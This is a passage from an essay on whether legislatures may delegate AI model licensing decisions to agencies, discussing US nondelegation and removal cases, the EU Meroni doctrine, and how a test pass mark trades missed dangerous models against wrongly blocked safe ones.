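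### What American courts require

The American constitution gives legislative power to Congress, and the nondelegation doctrine forbids Congress from delegating that power. In practice, courts require only an "intelligible principle", meaning that Congress must make clear the general policy and the limits of the agency's authority. The Supreme Court has struck down statutes on this ground only twice, both times in 1935, according to the Harvard Law Review's comment *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025).

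The case it discusses involved open redistribution. Telecommunications companies must pay into a fund that subsidises service for poor and rural customers, schools, libraries and rural hospitals. Each quarter the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) divides the fund's expected costs by the companies' expected revenue, and each company pays that share of its own revenue. The share was 25.2% in early 2022, so a company expecting $10 million in revenue owed $2.52 million. An advocacy group argued that Congress had to set a numerical limit on such charges.

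In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), six of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices rejected that argument. Congress had named the beneficiaries, described the services they should get, and told the FCC to collect a "sufficient" amount, which the Court read as both a minimum and a maximum. The Court added that careful wording can restrict an agency tightly, and that an agency can have boundless power even under a numerical limit. Congress could presumably create a similar levy on large AI developers to pay for small developers' safety tests. It would name who paid, who benefited and which costs qualified, and the agency would calculate the rate.

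The Court also let a private company prepare the FCC's figures, because the FCC can revise them and has the final say. It contrasted this with a law it had struck down in 1936, which let some coal producers set rules for the rest of their industry. Private auditors could therefore advise an AI licensing agency, but an industry body could not refuse licences on its own authority.

Notice & Comment, the blog of the Yale Journal on Regulation, suggests that the Court has lost interest in a stricter nondelegation rule because other changes also limit agencies' power. Courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency also needs clear permission from Congress to use a power of vast economic or political importance. In 2022, for example, the Court held that a general provision of the Clean Air Act did not let the Environmental Protection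 Agency push electricity generation away from coal. An agency that relied on an old product safety law to license frontier models would probably lose too.

A new statute that expressly created AI licences would avoid that problem, even if it gave little guidance on who should get them. In 1943 the Court upheld a law under which the FCC awarded radio licences in the "public interest, convenience, or necessity". A legislature that wants voters to know who chose the winners should therefore write a much more specific mandate than American courts require.

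U.S. courts limit Congress more strictly when it shields regulators from the president than when it delegates power to them. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), six of the nine Supreme Court justices held that the president may dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission without cause. The commission makes binding rules, decides cases and sues companies. The Court treated all three functions as executive power, which officials may use only if they answer to the president. The ruling formally covers one agency, but the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) describes similar protections at dozens of others as being on "precarious legal footing". On the same day, the Court upheld protections for the Federal Reserve's governors because of the Fed's distinct history.

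An official who refuses a company a licence is carrying out a federal law against a private party, so the president could almost certainly dismiss the heads of a federal AI licensing agency at will. This weakens the worry about insulated regulators in America, but it also means a president who wanted to help one developer could dismiss officials who were about to license its rival. The ruling concerns federal officers, so a state could still protect members of its own AI board from dismissal if its constitution allowed it.

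The Congressional Research Service lists ways for Congress to limit a president's control, such as requiring a minimum number of members or more than a simple majority for a decision. For licences, the effect would depend on whether applications are blocked or approved when the agency can't act. Suppose a five-member commission needs four votes to grant a licence, and the president dismisses the two members from the other party. The remaining three can't grant any licences, so no new model reaches the market. If applications were instead approved automatically unless four members rejected them within 90 days, the same dismissals would let every model through.

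Congress may also find such a delegation hard to reverse. Justice Neil Gorsuch pointed out in a separate opinion that a president would probably veto a law reducing his regulatory power, so Congress would need two-thirds of each house to pass it. In the EU, by contrast, either the Parliament or the Council can vote to end the Commission's power over the threshold. An American legislator who is unsure about an AI agency therefore has a strong reason to put an expiry date in the original statute.

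### What European courts require

In the EU, the Commission can use a delegated act to change only the non-essential parts of a law. In a 2012 case about sea border surveillance, the Court of Justice held that provisions requiring political choices are essential and belong to the legislature. The argument against delegation rests on a similar principle. The Commission could probably make modest changes to keep the compute threshold up to date, because the AI Act expressly provides for them. Using the same power to exempt all open-weight models would be much harder to defend.

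A separate rule, the Meroni doctrine, limits the powers that EU institutions can delegate to other bodies. In the 1950s the Commission's forerunner let private bodies run a scheme that charged users of scrap metal a levy and subsidised imported scrap. Meroni, an Italian steelmaker, challenged its bill. The Court ruled in 1958 that an institution may delegate only clearly defined executive powers, whose use courts can check against objective criteria. It may not delegate wide discretion that amounts to making economic policy.

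The Court applied the doctrine less strictly in 2014. The EU had let its securities agency restrict short selling, in which traders sell shares they have borrowed or don't yet own, hoping to buy them later for less. Britain argued that this gave the agency too much discretion. The Court disagreed, because the agency could act only when there was a cross-border threat to financial markets or stability and national regulators had not dealt with it adequately. The agency also had to consult other authorities, and its restrictions lapsed after three months unless it renewed them. So an EU agency may make decisions that cost some companies a lot of money if the law closely defines when it may do so.

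The AI Office is part of the Commission, so the Meroni doctrine doesn't limit it as it would a separate agency. A new EU agency could probably license models that met a standard set in law, much as the EU's aviation safety agency certifies aircraft. It probably could not refuse a licence whenever it thought a model's risks outweighed its benefits. When EU medicines law requires that kind of judgment, the European Medicines Agency assesses the drug and gives an opinion, and the Commission grants or refuses the authorisation. The same arrangement for AI would satisfy the courts, but the Commission, which is also unelected, would then choose the winners and losers.

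### A pass mark also picks winners

No part of this sorting yields a class of purely technical decisions. Suppose an agency will test 100 models, of which 10 are really dangerous. Its scientists can offer two pass marks:

- a strict mark fails 9 of the dangerous models, and 18 safe ones by mistake;
- a lenient mark fails 6 of the dangerous models, and 3 safe ones by mistake.

The strict mark stops three additional dangerous models but also blocks 15 additional safe ones. Better science might improve both tests, but it can't show whether stopping those three is worth blocking the 15. If the agency decides, it chooses between the interests of the public and those of the 15 models' developers, so a critic can fairly conclude that delegating the "technical" work also delegates a political decision.

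The best reply is that the legislature can fix the exchange in advance. Suppose it counts a missed dangerous model as 20 times as bad as a wrongly blocked safe one. The harm from each mark is then

- strict: 1 × 20 + 18 = 38;
- lenient: 4 × 20 + 3 = 83.

The agency must choose the strict mark. If the legislature had set the weight at 4, the totals would be 22 and 19, and the agency would have to choose the lenient mark. Either mark creates winners, but the legislature decides who they are when it sets the weight.

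Few legislators would want to write such a number, because choosing any weight means publicly accepting that some dangerous models will get through. They could instead vote on one that the agency proposes. Tucker suggests a similar arrangement for banking, in which politicians would decide or approve how resilient the financial system should be and leave regulators to achieve it.

A single weight also doesn't determine which developers the mistakes hurt. Two test methods might each block 18 safe models, but under one of them most of the 18 might be open-weight. A legislature could forbid the agency to use the method that is harder on one group unless that method is also safer. It can't foresee every group, so it has to check the results later. The agency could publish each year how many models passed and failed, broken down by the developer's size, country and release policy. Its power to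 set the pass mark could end unless legislators voted to renew it.

The EU's review of the threshold power is weaker than this. The Commission must report on its use of the power nine months before each five-year period ends, so the first report is due by November 1, 2028. The power then renews automatically unless the Parliament or the Council objects. A start-up that the rule wrongly held back in 2025 might close before that first report, so later review is a poor substitute for settling the largest choices at the beginning.

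A legislature can still stop officials from changing the distributive rule unnoticed by making statutes expire. Tucker's example is American antitrust law, whose statutes are very vague. When judges moved from one school of economic thought to another, they changed how the law treated large companies without a vote in Congress. If the statutes had expired every ten years, legislators would have had to decide whether they agreed with the change.
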